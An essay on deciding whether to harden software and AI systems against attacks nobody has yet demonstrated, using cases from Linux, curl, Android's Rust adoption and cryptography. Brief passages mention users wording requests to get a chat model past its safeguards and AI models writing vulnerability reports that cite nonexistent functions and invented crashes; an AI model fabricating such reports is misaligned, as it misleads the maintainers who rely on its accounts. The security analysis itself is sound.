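# Deploying safety mitigations against attacks not yet demonstrated

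## What counts as an undemonstrated attack, and what has to be decided

Much of computer security consists of fixing flaws after someone discovers them or detects an intruder. But defenders also hear of attacks that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has carried out. For example, a researcher argues that a processor leaks secrets, or an AI company suspects that its newest model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Protecting against such an attack costs money now or makes the system slower or less convenient, and the attack may never come. Software engineers have disagreed for decades about whether to add such protections anyway, and AI companies now face the same choice.

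### Flaws, exploits and defences

CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a system's security policy. Vulnerabilities can come from programming mistakes, bad configurations, or unexpected interactions between systems that are each sound on their own. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect. An exploit written only to show that an attack is possible is a proof of concept.

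A patch removes a flaw from software, while a mitigation makes an attack harder, rarer or less damaging and may leave the flaw in place. Microsoft's *MSRC Glossary* includes address space layout randomisation as a mitigation. Many attacks overrun a region of memory to steer the processor to an address that the attacker knows in advance. With randomisation, Windows moves programs and their data to different addresses each time the machine starts, so the attacker has to guess. The overrun bug remains, but randomisation also works against bugs that nobody has found yet, which no patch can do. Microsoft made this case in 2011, when it recommended randomisation and similar techniques to customers worried about unknown or unpatched flaws.

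Hardening means adding mitigations to a system without waiting for a report of a particular flaw. The US standards institute NIST defines it more narrowly, as eliminating a means of attack by patching or by switching off unneeded services. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security foundation, quotes that definition but uses a broader one that includes measures that only reduce the risk. MITRE's *Harden*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, places hardening mostly before a system goes into operation, when it has had no attackers. Speculative hardening is hardening against a kind of attack that nobody has demonstrated anywhere.

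To choose what to harden against, engineers write a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they can do and what they want. The second of the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is "What can go wrong?", and the answers can go well beyond what has already gone wrong. The model describes only the attacker's side. ianG (2013), a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, writes in *What is a secure conversation?* that the threat is the attacker's domain and the risk is the defender's. Risk varies by defender, since the same attack can ruin a bank but barely affect a hobbyists' forum.

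### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for an attack comes in four grades. The attack may be conjectured, argued from a known weakness, shown in the laboratory, or used in the wild, meaning by real attackers against real targets. Attacks on random-number generators include examples of all four. Encryption software uses these generators to make its secret keys, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

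In January 2014, subscribers to the same mailing list argued about which attacks on these generators were real. One subscriber, the cryptographer John Kelsey, had asked whether any of the many flawed generators in the literature had been flawed on purpose to give someone a secret way in, and how anybody would find out without a whistleblower. The possibility that some had been is a conjecture. Dual_EC, a generator that NIST had standardised, is an example of the second grade. Anyone who knew a hidden relation between two of its constants could predict its output, but outsiders could not tell whether whoever chose the constants had kept that relation. An example of the third grade dates from 1995, when two graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found that the Netscape browser started its generator from guessable values such as the time of day, and wrote a program that recovered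 the keys. Thieves had also exploited a weak generator in Java to steal bitcoins, which is an example of use in the wild.

In *What is an attack, and what is not an attack?*, ianG (2014) counted only the bitcoin theft as a validated attack. He wrote that the literature is theory and that laboratory attacks are experiments. His test was damage, because one can calculate a risk from losses and their frequency. He privately judged Dual_EC to be a real attack too, but could not put a figure on it. The grades are therefore no guide to the size of the harm, since a backdoor in Dual_EC, if someone did plant one, exposed far more than some bitcoin wallets.

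People use the word "theoretical" for all of the first three grades. When Linus Torvalds complained to fellow Linux developers about "completely theoretical attacks" on processors in *x86/uaccess* (2024), he meant attacks that had never turned up in practice, including those that work in a laboratory. In the 1990s, Microsoft applied the word to a flaw that had no exploit yet, and, according to OSVDB's *That Vulnerability is "Theoretical"!* (2017), the hacker group L0pht then wrote one. eWeek's *MS Watches as Vista Gets 0wn3d by Rootkit* (2006) even described the success of a "theoretical attack" that the researcher Joanna Rutkowska had just carried out in front of an audience. She filled the memory until Windows Vista moved an idle driver out to disk, then ran her own code inside that driver, defeating a protection meant to keep unsigned drivers out of the core of the system.

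Official scales draw the line elsewhere. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, used to label a flaw Unproven if an exploit was "entirely theoretical", a wording that CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* preserves. A proof of concept moved the flaw out of that class. Version 4 instead uses the values Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked, and a flaw counts as Attacked once a toolkit for exploiting it exists, even if nobody has reported an attack. A second scheme, SSVC, helps organisations decide which flaws to deal with first, and uses the values None, Public PoC and Active. CERT/CC's *Exploitation*, which defines these values, allows a flaw to be rated Public PoC without a published exploit if the method for exploiting it is well known. Two engineers can therefore agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree on whether it is theoretical, so it saves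 time to ask which grade they mean.

### Why the absence of observed attacks is weak evidence

Some attacks can happen without anyone being able to see them, which weakens the natural reply to a warning, that nobody has seen the attack. John Kelsey (2014), answering ianG in the same exchange, pointed to internet-connected appliances that had generated their keys with far too little randomness. Anyone could confirm the weakness, but nobody knew whether an attacker had ever used it. He also cited electronic voting machines, which years of research had shown to have many security flaws. He knew of no documented election fraud in the United States that used them, but he thought it would be imprudent to infer that nobody had tried or would try. In his view, the damage that victims can count is a lower bound on what attackers do.

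The SSVC scale has this limit built in. Analysts rate a flaw Active only when there is shared, reliable evidence that attackers are using it and credible public reporting, so if a victim keeps a break-in quiet and no exploit is public, the rating stays at None. An earlier version gave the middle value to private evidence that somebody vouched for. CERT/CC warns that the rating describes the present and is not a forecast. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds in its guide that the rating does not measure how hard an exploit would be to develop, and advises analysts to date their answers.

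A year with no sign of an attack should reassure a defender more if they would probably have noticed one. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are already using some flaw, and a 20% chance of noticing them within a year if they are. After a year with no sign of them, the defender's estimate should fall from 50% to about 44%. If the chance of noticing were 95%, it should fall below 5%. A year with no sign of ransomware is therefore much more reassuring than a year with no sign of espionage, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves when they demand payment.

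An attack may also be possible but not yet worth the effort. A thief who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to spend months exploiting a subtle flaw in a processor. He may try it later, when stolen passwords stop working or somebody publishes a tool that does the hard part. Kelsey thought that costs and benefits explain the behavior of criminals fairly well, but explain governments, terrorists and ideologues much less well. An attack no thief would bother with may therefore still appeal to an intelligence agency.

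A defence also affects whether the attack is ever observed. MITRE describes hardening as a way to increase the effort needed to break in, and if it succeeds, attackers go elsewhere. Once everyone has installed a mitigation, ten years without an attack would be expected whether the attack was never coming or the mitigation worked. We could distinguish these explanations only by comparing the protected systems with similar ones that lack the mitigation.

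Still, silence about an attack is not a reason to believe in it. ianG, crediting the security analyst Dan Geer, remarked that without evidence nobody can tell myth, fear, marketing, fraud and self-deception apart, and the security industry has products to sell. A subscriber signing as Ted had complained a little earlier that it is not enough to say an attacker "could" do something. He wanted to know what goal the attacker would achieve, and how much inconvenience and extra hardware preventing the attack was worth.

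### The decision rule

Ted's last question has a standard answer in terms of expected loss. A defender should adopt a mitigation if

e × p × L > c

Here c is the mitigation's yearly cost, p is the chance that the attack happens in a year if the defender does nothing, L is the loss it would cause before defenders could respond, and e is the share of that loss the mitigation would prevent.

A mitigation that costs $100,000 a year and would avoid half of a $5 million loss (e = 0.5) has an expected annual benefit of $2.5 million × p. That exceeds the cost when p is above 4%, or roughly one attack in 25 years. In general, the break-even probability is c / (e × L). It rises to 8% if the mitigation avoids only a quarter of the $5 million loss, and drops to 0.4% if it avoids half of a $50 million loss. Two people who agree on how likely an attack is can therefore reach opposite decisions because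 they disagree about the damage.

When no attack has been seen, a defender has no past frequency from which to estimate p, but can usually find c by switching the mitigation on and measuring. L has to be estimated, and not all of it is money. Kelsey asked what price one would put on the years of mass surveillance of private communications that whistleblowers had just exposed. Still, an organisation knows roughly what it holds and how fast its staff can react. Estimating e is harder without an attack to test against, though the mitigation's design gives some idea. Address randomisation, for instance, fully protects a program only if every component the program loads supports it, so a program with one old component gets less than the full benefit.

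In a second message, ianG (2014) wrote that with a history of attacks, one can estimate the budget by multiplying probability by damage. With no history and no compliance rules to follow, the inputs are "all judgement calls", and the person who makes them is responsible for them. If nothing goes wrong, a finance chief looks good for having spent as little as possible and a security chief for having spent as much as possible, so he expected the first to lean towards spending nothing on unproven threats and the second towards spending more. Geer (2014), who joined the exchange the same day, proposed that the security chief get management to accept an outside estimate of the share of the computing budget that should go to security, then spend all of it on whatever gives the most protection per dollar. This settles the total without anyone having to know the probability of an attack, but choosing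 whether to spend the next dollar on an attack nobody has seen or on one that happens every week still requires at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

The rule is still somewhat useful. Few people can say how likely an unprecedented attack is, but many would be willing to say whether its probability is above or below 4% a year.

### What can be undemonstrated about an AI system

With ordinary software the doubt is mostly about whether anyone can exploit a flaw, and whether anyone will. With an AI system there is a further doubt, about whether the thing the attacker is after exists at all. Imagine a company that already trains its chat model to refuse dangerous requests and is considering an additional filter on the answers, because it fears that someone could use the model to make a biological weapon. The company may be unsure of any of the following:

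- whether the model has the dangerous ability, that is, whether it gives real uplift, a better chance of success than the person would have with a search engine and a textbook;
- whether a user can bypass the existing safeguards, by wording a request so that the model answers after all, or by stealing the model weights (the numbers that make up the model) and running it without them;
- whether anybody would in fact use the model to do this harm.

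Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, that its safeguards can fail, and that people intend to misuse it can differ in strength, and proof of one is not proof of another. A researcher who gets a model to give forbidden answers has shown that its safeguards can fail, but not that it has a dangerous ability if the answers are wrong or available in any university library. An experiment in which volunteers do better with the model's help does not show how many people want to carry out an attack. The company can test the model's ability and safeguards itself, but it cannot test the intentions of strangers.

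In the rule, p is now the product of three probabilities. Suppose the company puts the chance that the model has the ability at 50%, the chance that a determined user could get past the present safeguards at 80%, and the chance that somebody would try in a given year and carry it through at 10%. Then p is 4%. Tests that confirmed the ability would double p to 8%, even though nobody has attacked anything, and tests that ruled it out would reduce p to zero. Whether people could also get around the new filter is counted in e. The loss from a biological weapon would put the break-even point far below the 4% in the software example.

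People who have to decide without knowing p tend to take one of three positions. The first is to spend nothing on a particular attack until somebody has shown it working, because the cost of the defence is certain and the attack is not. The second is to harden in advance on the strength of a sound argument alone, because the first demonstration may itself be the disaster. The third, which has its own economic models, is to invest in stages, buying cheap protection early and committing to expensive protection only as the evidence moves up the grades.

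## The case for waiting until an attack is shown

Many defenders of waiting maintain software that nearly everyone uses. A mitigation immediately slows their programs or takes hours of their work, and these maintainers receive more warnings than they can comfortably check. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, put the case bluntly in October 2024, when he complained about "completely theoretical attacks" during an argument over one slow instruction.

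### The dispute over a Linux barrier

Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions before checking whether they should run. If they shouldn't have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can sometimes infer secret data from those traces. Researchers published one such attack on Intel chips, Meltdown, in 2018.

The Linux function copy_from_user() is exposed to such attacks because it copies data from an address that a program supplies. A malicious program can supply an address in memory reserved for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel rejects such addresses, but the processor may start copying before the check finishes. Developers therefore added a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check. They explained in the Linux kernel's *uaccess* change that a program might otherwise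 be able to infer the kernel's data.

The barrier was slow, so *x86/uaccess* (Poimboeuf, 2024) proposed replacing it with address masking. Kernel addresses have their top bit set, and masking turns any such address into one that is certain to fail, so the processor can't load a secret and doesn't need to wait. Linux had already used the same method in related functions for 18 months.

Andrew Cooper (2024), of the software company Citrix, replied in the same thread that masking is unsafe on AMD processors. The masking checks only the top bit of a 64-bit address, but an AMD processor running ahead uses a lower one, bit 47, to look the address up. If a program supplies an invalid address with the top bit clear and bit 47 set, the masking leaves it unchanged. The processor then treats it as a kernel address and loads the kernel's data before detecting the error. Cooper thought this was harder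 to exploit than Meltdown, but academics had been studying the behaviour for four years. Torvalds searched his email and the kernel's mailing-list archive for AMD's advisory about it and found nothing.

Nobody in the thread knew whether the leak could happen. Linux surrounds each copy with a pair of instructions that switch access to the program's memory on and off, and there was no danger if those instructions made the processor wait. Torvalds guessed from timings on his own machines that they did. Cooper had not tested it and left the question to AMD. Poimboeuf revised his patches on the assumption that masking was safe for now, which Cooper found very worrying. Cooper wrote that pretending a flaw does not exist in order to go faster is different from not knowing about it. He could more or less accept the developers disregarding the flaw if they said so openly.

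Some newer Intel chips let programs store their own data in the upper bits of an address, so the kernel could not simply reject every address with unusual upper bits. Torvalds had trouble finding out which chips had the feature.

On 20 October Poimboeuf asked for some protection until the developers knew, rather than just thought, that they were safe. Torvalds refused, saying he was fed up with buggy hardware and with attacks that had "never actually shown themselves to be used in practice". He said the hardware makers should answer yes or no, and that if they could not be bothered to, Linux would "just sit tight".

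His reason was partly about who should bear the burden of a hardware fault. Cooper said the barrier reduced performance by 7%, and Torvalds agreed. Both men resented that software developers had to deal with faults in chips that other companies sold at ever higher prices. The manufacturer was also best placed to say whether the fault was real. If Linux accepts slower performance to guard against every possible hardware fault, a chip maker has less reason to investigate. Refusing puts some pressure on the company, but in the meantime it leaves computer owners exposed, and they had no part in designing the chip.

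Three days later Borislav Petkov (2024), another kernel developer, answered that the pair of instructions does make the processor wait in AMD's Zen 4 and older designs, but not in the newer Zen 5. Torvalds wrote a fix the same day that compares each address with the highest one a program may use, instead of checking only the top bit. When he applied it on 25 October, he still doubted that even Zen 5 leaked anything usable. Masking replaced the barrier at the end of the month, and Larabel (2024), in *Linus Torvalds Lands A 2.6% Performance Improvement With Minor Linux Kernel Patch*, reported the gain on an Intel benchmark. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2024-50102 Detail*, lists the flaw as a vulnerability in Linux, although Torvalds thought the blame belonged elsewhere.

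Waiting had little downside here because somebody could find out within days whether Zen 5 behaved as Cooper feared, and it spared Linux an interim protection that might have been slow. But Torvalds did not keep to the standard he had announced. He had asked for attacks used in practice, and although nobody showed him one, he wrote a fix once he knew that Zen 5 had the weakness.

### Herley's ratchet

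Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has a more general reason for being slow to add mitigations, which is that defenders can hardly ever discover that one was unnecessary. The argument of Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, has four steps:

1. A secure system is one that will not suffer a bad outcome. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no quiet period shows that it is secure, because the break-in may still be to come.
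2. To say that a measure X is necessary for security is to say that every system without X is insecure. Only a secure system that lacks X could refute this.
3. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so nobody can ever produce the refuting example.
4. An attack that someone has observed or merely imagined can therefore argue a measure in, but no observation can argue one out. The list of measures only grows.

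Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are about 309 million such passwords, few enough for a computer to try them all. Someone who believes that longer passwords are necessary can still say that the account may be broken into next year, and can repeat this every year.

The weaker claim that X improves security is not much easier to disprove. If people who use X suffer as many break-ins as people who do not, its advocates can answer that X is a second line of defence that has not been needed yet, or that attackers currently have an easier way in. The attack may also be too rare for a difference to show. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years.

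Security measures that nobody can rule out accumulate until people cannot follow them all. Using a different password for each account stops a leak at one company from exposing a person's other accounts. But someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 525 to remember which belongs to which account. The total is equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. Nobody can say which rules to drop first, either. Herley found no evidence that any of the common password advice improves outcomes, and he cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed widely about which recommendations matter. He considers the waste less serious when the work is done once, as with a formal proof that a program is correct, than when it recurs. The overhead of the Linux barrier recurred with every copy.

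Herley concedes that the proof does not cover claims that a measure is sufficient, since one successful attack on a system that has the measure refutes them. It also does not cover claims with a deadline. The claim "this password will be guessed within two years" is refuted if nobody guesses the password in that time, but without the deadline no amount of waiting could refute it. A maintainer could therefore ask anyone who proposes a mitigation to say what will happen without it, to whom and by when.

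A forecast of a rare attack has to be a probability, and evidence against it builds up slowly when no attack occurs. If an attack has a 4% chance of happening each year, a decade will pass without it about two times in three. Testing the forecast also requires leaving some systems unprotected, which is tolerable for a shopping account but not where the first loss would be ruinous.

The Linux dispute suggests that evidence can sometimes show a measure is unnecessary. One claim was that a Zen 4 machine needed the barrier against Cooper's leak. That claim concerned one attack and one mechanism, and a fact about the chip refuted it. Herley's proof applies to claims about security against every attack for an unlimited time. An advocate who describes the attack more precisely gives others more to check.

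The ratchet is an argument for being strict about which measures to adopt, because defenders will rarely remove them. It is not strictly an argument for waiting, since a measure against a real attack can outlive its usefulness just as easily as one against an imagined attack. Requiring a demonstration is one way to be strict. Another is to estimate the break-even probability and set a date for reviewing it, which does not require anyone to show that the measure is necessary. Herley thinks probabilities are useful here, provided that the estimates assume attackers with realistic knowledge and costs.

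### Building for needs that may never come

Software designers have a similar rule about features. "You aren't gonna need it" is a slogan from Extreme Programming, a movement of the late 1990s that urged programmers to write only what the present task requires. Martin Fowler's *Refactoring* (1999) lists "speculative generality", meaning code added for a future use that has not arrived, as a sign of bad code. In a 2015 essay on the slogan, Fowler argued that building a feature early takes work, delays more useful work, and complicates every later change. If the need does arrive, it may differ from what the programmer imagined, so that somebody has to build the feature again.

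All of these drawbacks apply to mitigations. The Linux masking is an example of the last one, since its designers assumed that the top bit would identify a kernel address, which was not true on AMD's chips.

However, the slogan holds only if building later is nearly as good as building now. Customers ask for a feature they lack and can usually wait for the next release, but attackers look for missing protections without announcing it, so defenders may not learn that a protection was needed until the loss occurs. Herley quotes a textbook principle that defenders should expect an intruder to use "any available means of penetration". If intruders literally did this, every missing protection would be needed and the design argument would fail completely.

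Herley argues that many possible attacks never happen because attackers have limited knowledge and resources. Attackers determine which defenses are needed, but they tend to choose attacks that take little effort. The design argument for waiting until a need appears therefore applies fairly well to attacks that take more effort than those that already work, and poorly to attacks that become easy as soon as one person publishes the method.

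The case for waiting also depends on how fast the defender can respond. Fowler exempted work that makes software easier to change from his rule, and the equivalent in security is work that lets a defender write and distribute fixes quickly. A defender who can do this can leave more mitigations for later. Adam Barth and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a defender who only reacts to attacks does nearly as well as one who plans ahead.

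### Movie-plot threats

A defender who rightly expects an attack may still prepare for the wrong one. Schneier (2005), in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, complained that the American government was defending against scenarios vivid enough for a film, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. Such a defence works only if the guess is right, so a government that spends billions on protecting subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus. The protection may even have led them to choose the bus, in which case the public is no safer overall. Schneier also thought that officials defend particular targets to protect their careers, because after an attack nobody accepts "we didn't know the target" as an excuse.

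In the decision rule, displacement lowers e, the share of the loss that a mitigation prevents. The $100,000 mitigation in the earlier example breaks even at a 4% yearly chance of attack. If half of the attacks it stops do equal damage elsewhere in the same organisation, the break-even chance doubles to 8%. If those attacks move to a neighbour instead, the organisation's own break-even chance stays at 4% and the neighbour bears the loss.

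How much displacement matters depends on what else the attacker can reach. Schneier allowed that some targets, such as aeroplanes, are more attractive than others because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard. Pushing an attacker from a plane to a bus would still save lives. Forcing a thief to switch from a cheap attack to an expensive one also helps, because some thieves will give up.

Waiting for a demonstration does not prevent the mistake Schneier describes, since most of his examples are measures that followed real attacks. Airlines banned small blades after the hijackings of September 2001 and made passengers take off their shoes after Richard Reid hid a bomb in his, and police searched subway passengers after the London bombings. In each case the authorities prepared for the same attack again. Schneier objected to narrow defences, whether or not the attack had been demonstrated. He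 wanted the money to go to intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help against any plot. Address randomisation is a similarly broad measure in software. His argument therefore counts against a defence built for one imagined attack but supports some kinds of hardening in advance.

### Why maintainers ask for a proof of concept

Maintainers who want to be strict about warnings usually ask for a proof of concept. The recent history of curl, a program and library for transferring data, shows why. Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in *The pressure* that the software has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

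From 2019 the curl project offered money for reports of vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, this brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. But the share of reports that the team confirmed fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, and he put much of the blame on text made up by AI models. One report he analyzes in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that does not exist and quoted a debugger session and a crash that never happened. Anyone can generate such a report in moments, but the team needs hours or days to assess it.

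Stenberg's rule, which It's FOSS quoted in January 2026, is that nobody should report a vulnerability unless they understand it and can reproduce it. Anyone who tries to reproduce an invented crash before reporting it will find that it doesn't happen. The rule requires the person making the claim to do the checking instead of the maintainers, much as Torvalds wanted the chip makers to do it.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg knew they might keep coming anyway, but preferred not to "overplan" for something that might not happen. They did keep coming, and the team responded as the problem developed. It first moved its reporting system to GitHub, decided this had been a mistake, and moved back in March. It refused all reports in July. In October it began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help. Not planning ahead was reasonable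 here because the team could reverse a bad decision within weeks.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April invented reports were no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed was back to 15 or 16%, although nearly every report involved AI. By late October the team was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. Stenberg also remarked in *ignore the slop* (2026) that producing a proof of concept for a flaw used to be really complicated and now takes "a prompt or two".

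In November a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with code to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Reproducing a bug proves that it exists, but not that it puts anyone in danger. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that many of the flaws AI models now report require combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. He now aims to reject more reports of flaws that hurt no user or existing application. This is close to the position of ianG, who counted an attack as validated only when it had done damage.

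But curl does not wait for damage when a flaw is serious. In October 2026 the project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one report, which led to its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). According to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2*, a malicious server could corrupt the memory of a computer that was uploading a file to it, and the person who found the flaw had used it to run his own code there. The developers brought the release forward even though they expected most real attacks to cause only a crash.

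The flaw had been in curl since version 8.12.0, so it was there during the July pause. In August, Stenberg had written in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause went fine, though he added that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it.

### Waiting for someone to build the weapon

A proof of concept for a serious flaw often needs little more work to become a usable attack. Defenders who wait for one are relying on the first person who builds it to be well-intentioned. Stenberg himself noted in April that criminals can use the same AI tools to find the same problems before projects have the time and people to fix them.

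Demonstrating an attack has become much cheaper. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that OpenAI ran in mid-October with an unreleased model. The search found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits, each of which turns an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The exploits cost about $1,279 each, whereas the hacking contest Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 for one. At that price, it is fair to ask an honest researcher for a demonstration. But an attacker with a comparable model can afford one too, so the absence of a public exploit is weaker evidence than it used to be that an attack is hard.

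A demonstration may also leave little time to respond. Hackaday reports on another Linux flaw from the same month, which lets an attacker take over certain servers over the internet without logging in. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof of concept. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major distributors, still listed their systems as vulnerable. The researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that were reachable in the way the exploit requires, and he was already seeing scans that appeared to be searches for them. Nobody had yet reported mass attacks. A defender who waited for evidence of real attacks would have had no reason to act until the scans turned into break-ins.

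Owners of these servers did have an easy way to block the attack. Red Hat and another distributor, AlmaLinux, published firewall rules that block the unusual packets the attack depends on. Almost no legitimate traffic uses such packets, so an owner would have gained practically nothing by waiting for the first break-in before adding the rules.

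## The case for hardening before an attack is shown

Adding a firewall rule takes minutes, so the server owners could decide late without losing much. Other protections take years to install, or cannot be added to a finished product at all. A government may need a decade or more to put new encryption in all its systems, and if it waits for a demonstrated attack, it may finish long after the attacks begin. Advocates of early hardening also have arguments that apply to quicker defences. The first is that a known weakness is reason enough to act.

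### Attacks get better

Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis*, repeated a saying from inside the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency: "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse." Once somebody publishes a method of breaking codes, it stays known and others can improve on it. Schneier suggested considering 3,072-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, when people were still moving from 1,024 bits to 2,048.

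The hacker group L0pht, which wrote an exploit after Microsoft dismissed a flaw, turned the same idea into a slogan. On its website, the group quoted Microsoft calling a vulnerability "completely theoretical" and replied, "L0pht, Making the theoretical practical since 1992." When OSVDB tried to find out which flaw this was, former members remembered different ones. They dated the slogan to about 1995 and said they had backdated it to the group's founding. But one member, Mudge, linked it to Microsoft's dismissal of L0phtCrack, a program that *Hackers keep the heat on Windows NT security* (Lange, 1997) described as a new way to recover Windows NT users' passwords. Mudge told a similar story about the mail program Sendmail. Its developer had told him in person that one version contained no buffer overflows, and Mudge published an exploit for one.

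John Kelsey made a similar argument in his exchange with ianG. He thought defenders should at least assume that laboratory attacks which would work in the field are typical of what the NSA and similar agencies are doing.

These stories come from people who succeeded, and L0pht had no reason to advertise the flaws it failed to exploit. An attack can also improve a lot without becoming practical. Suppose researchers cut the work needed to break a cipher from 2^120 steps to 2^110. The attack would be about a thousand times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years. Some theoretical attacks do become practical, including those on the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but the saying doesn't specify how fast attacks improve. If every known weakness justified a defence, Herley's list of measures would grow even faster.

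The saying does affect how to estimate p, the yearly chance of attack in the decision rule. If attack methods only improve, p for an unprotected system will tend to rise. A defender choosing equipment that will be used for twenty years should therefore consider the chance of attack over all twenty, even if the chance this year is close to zero.

### Stopping a whole class of attacks

Daniel Gruss, who studies attacks on hardware at Graz University of Technology, doubts that defenders can list the threats in advance. In *Every Threat Model is Wrong*, he points out that attackers step outside whatever threat model the designers wrote. Manufacturers have told researchers that a working attack is "not part of our threat model", but excluding an attack from the model does not stop it.

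Rowhammer is one of Gruss's examples. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip makes neighbouring cells lose charge faster, which can change their data. Gruss proposes storing a cryptographic checksum with the data, so that the computer can detect any number of changed bits and search for the correct values. An attacker could then slow the machine down but not corrupt its data unnoticed. The designers would not need to predict which bits an attacker would change or how.

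Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea to software. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write beyond the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. Rust prevents most such mistakes, either by rejecting the program during compilation or by checking it while it runs. Google introduced Rust into Android in 2021, mainly for new code. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The share across the industry is usually about 70%.

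Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared the vulnerability rates of the two kinds of code. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million. One vulnerability is a very small sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if five more remain undiscovered, the rate is only 1.2 per million lines.

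That single flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. About 4% of Android's Rust code sits in blocks that allow operations the compiler cannot verify, so some memory errors remain possible. But Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large pieces of data with memory the program cannot access, so writing past the end crashes the program instead of silently corrupting other data. This made the flaw impossible to exploit, although nobody had designed Scudo with CrabbyAVIF in mind.

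Google saved time by using Rust, although hardening usually adds work. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. If these savings exceed the cost of training programmers, c in the decision rule is negative for new code, and Google should use Rust even if it expects no attacks.

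However, attackers have exploited memory errors for decades, so Google could be confident that more would turn up without knowing where. The Android figures support hardening against unknown examples of a familiar attack much more strongly than they support hardening against a kind of attack that nobody has carried out.

A defence against one class of flaw also leaves the others open. In May 2026 Hackaday described a flaw in the tool that lets developers control an Android phone from a computer. The phone compares the computer's certificate with those it trusts, and gets 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and -1 if the certificates are of different types. The code treated any nonzero result as a match, so an attacker could get in by presenting a certificate of the wrong type. The program used memory correctly. Rust makes programmers write out such a check explicitly, but they can still write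 it incorrectly.

Privilege separation limits the damage from many kinds of programming mistake. Programmers split a program into parts and give each part only the permissions it needs, so that someone who breaks into the exposed part gains little. OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, adopted this design in 2002. In June of that year Theo de Raadt, who leads the project that develops it, warned of a serious flaw and urged users to turn on privilege separation, which let them protect themselves before anyone had published the details.

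The design fails if an attacker can get in outside the divisions. A phone's modem, for example, runs its own operating system. An attacker who takes it over may bypass the phone's main defences, according to Jacobs in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*.

### Building protection in from the start

The modem also shows how hard it is to add protection later. Its software consists of tens of megabytes of mostly secret C and C++ code, which manufacturers have built up over decades. Google's researchers found more than two dozen vulnerabilities in one family of modems, 18 of them severe. Fixing those left the rest of the code as exposed as before, and Jacobs considers a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term. Google instead replaced one exposed part, which reads replies from the internet's address directory, with 371 kilobytes of Rust. The rest of Android has the same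 problem on a larger scale. The Android Open Source Project said that over 70% of the platform was memory-unsafe code and that rewriting all of it was not feasible.

Hardware can be worse, because some of it cannot be changed after purchase. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that the components that check whether a device's built-in software is genuine may be difficult or impossible to update, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The agency said that buying equipment without the newest protection could therefore mean costly replacement later. The US budget office has also told civilian agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography during normal hardware replacement and software development, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*.

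Protecting against an attack can cost less at design time than later, which justifies early protection against some imagined attacks but not all of them. Suppose a protection costs $1 million to include in a design and $10 million to add later. Ignoring any losses before it is added, including it from the start is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above 10%. But if a designer can imagine twenty such attacks and only one will happen, protecting against all of them at the start would cost $20 million, while adding the one needed protection later would cost $10 million.

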